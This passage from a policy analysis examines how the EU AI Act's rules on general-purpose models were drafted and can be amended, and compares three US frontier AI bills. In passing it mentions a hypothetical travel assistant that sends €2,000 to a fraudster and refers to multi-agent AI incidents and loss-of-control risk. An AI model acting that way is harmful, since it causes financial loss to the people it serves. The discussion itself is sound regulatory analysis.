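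Risto Uuk of FLI, who worked on these provisions, answers that the process did what it should. In Tech Policy Press, he stresses that the Act deliberately left the details of the duties to a code that experts can rewrite without reopening the law. The Act also created an AI Office, which now has more than 125 staff, and a panel of 60 independent scientists who must not have ties to AI providers. He grants that this doesn't prove the rules work.

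Both men have a stake in the answer. Mazzini wrote the version that others rebuilt, and Uuk's organisation campaigned for the rebuilding.

Mazzini's criticism is fair for the systemic-risk rules but much less so for the basic duties on model providers. The systemic-risk rules show signs of haste, such as a recital that still describes a test the drafters had moved elsewhere. The basic duties go back to drafts of May 2022, so they were not written in a panic. Haste also did not cause the worst delay, because lawmakers postponed the rules that the Commission had prepared for years, while the rules added late began on time.

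A separate, careful law might also never have been passed. Compensation was left to a separate law, which was held back for the AI Act until support for it had gone. Renda's sunrise clauses have a related weakness, because someone has to decide when they take effect. The Commission is already supposed to keep the compute threshold up to date, but had not changed it by July 2026. Still, Renda is right that nobody outside the negotiations could check the threshold before it became law, and the drafts contain no explanation for it.

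### Waiting for a warning shot

People who work on AI risk use "warning shot" to mean an incident serious enough to frighten governments but small enough to recover from. Some of them advise saving political effort until one happens.

An unfamiliar risk has few supporters, and a defeat can leave nobody arguing for a rule on it, as happened after the expert group cut its section on long-term risk. The lobbying studies also suggest that people who want rules do better when an issue is contested. In the data of Dür and colleagues, citizen groups scored 28 on average on issues where lobbyists were far apart and 16 where they were close together, while business groups scored −9 and 10. An incident that turns a little-noticed technical question into a public dispute should therefore favour campaigners.

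Advocates cannot control when a shock happens. ChatGPT, the Almendralejo case and the agent incidents of 2026 all came too late for at least one institution to react easily. Only the Grok scandal came while both the Council and Parliament could still do so.

Even a well-timed shock mostly helps people who have text ready, as FLI had before ChatGPT. For the deepfake ban, lawmakers could borrow definitions from the 2024 directive, but nobody had equivalent definitions for agents.

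A shock can also point lawmakers at the wrong target. Parliament's lead negotiators first responded to ChatGPT by trying to add text generators to the high-risk list, and the Grok scandal was partly about bikini pictures, which the ban then exempted. In both cases the product in the news shaped the first idea, and lawmakers later had to narrow it. For a risk like loss of control, there may be no small incident before the large one, in which case waiting for a shock is bad advice.

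It makes some sense to wait before publicising a new risk, but no sense to delay drafting a rule on it. A usable clause takes a small organisation a few months of one lawyer's time to write, and it can still be used later.

### Ways in after adoption

The Act also leaves several routes open for changing the rules, and they are narrower than their number suggests.

| Way in | Who decides | What limits it |
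|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Commission, by delegated act | Changes which models are in the top class, not what their providers must do |
| Designating a model | Commission, on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel | One model at a time, and only on the Act's criteria |
| High-risk list | Commission, by delegated act | New uses only within the eight existing areas, and only if the risk matches that of listed uses |
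| Bans | Parliament and Council | The Commission's yearly review only produces findings |
| Code of practice | AI Office and the experts it appoints | Voluntary, and cannot create duties that the Act lacks |
| Amending law | Parliament and Council | Only the Commission can propose one |

A delegated act takes effect only if neither Parliament nor the Council objects within three months, a period that either can extend by another three. The Commission's power to adopt these acts runs for five years from August 2024 and renews unless either institution opposes it. Under the EU treaties, a delegated act cannot change the essential elements of a law. The Commission can therefore add a use to the high-risk list, but it cannot add a ninth area or a new ban.

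The high-risk list does not help with the travel assistant that sends €2,000 to a fraudster, because booking holidays belongs to none of the eight areas. A lower compute threshold would bring in more models, but the travel company did not train one. The code of practice could ask for better tests of how models behave with access to tools, but only from the developers of the top models and only for large-scale dangers. A rule for the travel company needs an amending law.

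Amending a law can be fairly quick, but a few weeks is not enough. The Omnibus took eight months from proposal to entry into force, under a hard deadline. In June 2025 the Council's Polish presidency discussed delaying the rules on general-purpose models, which were due to start on 2 August. Foster (2025), a consultant at a public-affairs firm, pointed out in the comment *Why the European Commission cannot (and should not) seek to turn back* that a delay required passing a law in under two months, and thought the idea had come much too late. The rules began on schedule.

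These routes may matter more than the original text. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) reports a consensus among European AI experts, who answered two rounds of questions in mid-2024, that keeping AI rules up to date depends more on implementation and enforcement than on the law's scope or technical detail. The panel was small, with 29 of the 203 people invited taking part, and only two of the 22 first-round answers came from industry. The postponement of the hiring rules supports the experts' view, but the lack of rules on agents counts against it, because enforcement has no effect on a company that has no legal duty.

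### The American frontier AI bills

The US Congress is now at a stage where advocates can use some of this. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published in the newsletter Transformer on 4 December 2026, compares three proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican in the House, goes furthest. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before any use, including by the company's own staff. Models would have to meet government standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The Commerce Department's AI centre, CAISI, could also limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR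 Act would require approval before release. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. Both of these bills rely on independent organisations to do the checking.

In June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on a draft by Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte under which federal law would override state laws on the same subject for three years. The bill that followed on 23 July also aimed at uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). None of the three December texts overrides stronger state laws.

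In between, a coalition that included FLI responded to a summer of incidents with demands it had ready. In a letter to the Senate published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) on 16 September, it cited "this summer’s wave of multi-agent AI incidents" and asked for binding standards set by government, mandatory independent evaluations, and a federal floor that states could exceed. Eleven weeks later, all three bills included such a floor, and the SAFE draft also included binding government standards. This is roughly the sequence Birkland would expect after such an event, though the letter may have had little to do with the bills, since the November elections also gave Democrats control of Congress from January.

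The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and bills that have not passed by then lapse. Sponsors will have to introduce their texts again, so for practical purposes the December bills are drafts. Adding a clause to one of them now requires persuading a single sponsor, but once a committee picks a text to work from, it will require a majority. In the AI Act, the ban on live police identification survived hard bargaining largely because it was in the first text, while Parliament had to give up its ban on emotion recognition by police. If the committee starts from FRONTIER, supporters of binding standards will have to bargain to add them, whereas if it starts from SAFE, opponents will have to bargain to remove them.

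Most of the SAFE draft's measures would begin only 18 months after it passed, which Hashim and colleagues call its biggest problem. If the president signed it in July 2027, they would start in January 2029. The exception is the Commerce Secretary's power to issue emergency halting orders, which would exist almost at once. The EU's AI Act had the same weakness, with its bans applying first and its high-risk duties late. Supporters of SAFE could therefore ask for more rules that take effect early, such as a plain duty to report incidents, and expect the 18-month delay to grow.

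MONITOR has a different advantage, because its approval requirement, as Hashim and colleagues describe it, in effect formalises what the Trump administration already does. EU governments accepted the ban on scraping images of faces partly because privacy regulators were already fining companies for it. A licence that companies already need in practice should likewise be easier to vote for than a new one.

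The European comparison is of limited use in the US because, unlike most Commission proposals, most bills in Congress do not become law. Saxena (2026) noted in September that none of the bills in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* had reached the House floor. A bill also needs the president's signature and, in practice, 60 votes in the Senate. Supporters will probably have to decide whether to accept a weaker law, and the EU cases are less help with that decision.

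Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues against taking such an offer. He considered a leaked draft that the AI company Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers weaker than the July bill, and thought it could use up the current chance to legislate and forestall stronger rules later. The AI Act's history gives this mixed support. A duty to label deepfakes did not stop lawmakers from banning the apps two years later, though the ban took a scandal and a law that happened to be open to amendment. But the exclusion for military use has only grown.

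In the United States, a weak federal law would do the most harm if it also preempted state laws. Without preemption, stronger state laws would stay in force and Congress could return to the subject. The three-year preemption in the June draft would remove those state laws for longer than the AI Act took to go from proposal to political agreement.
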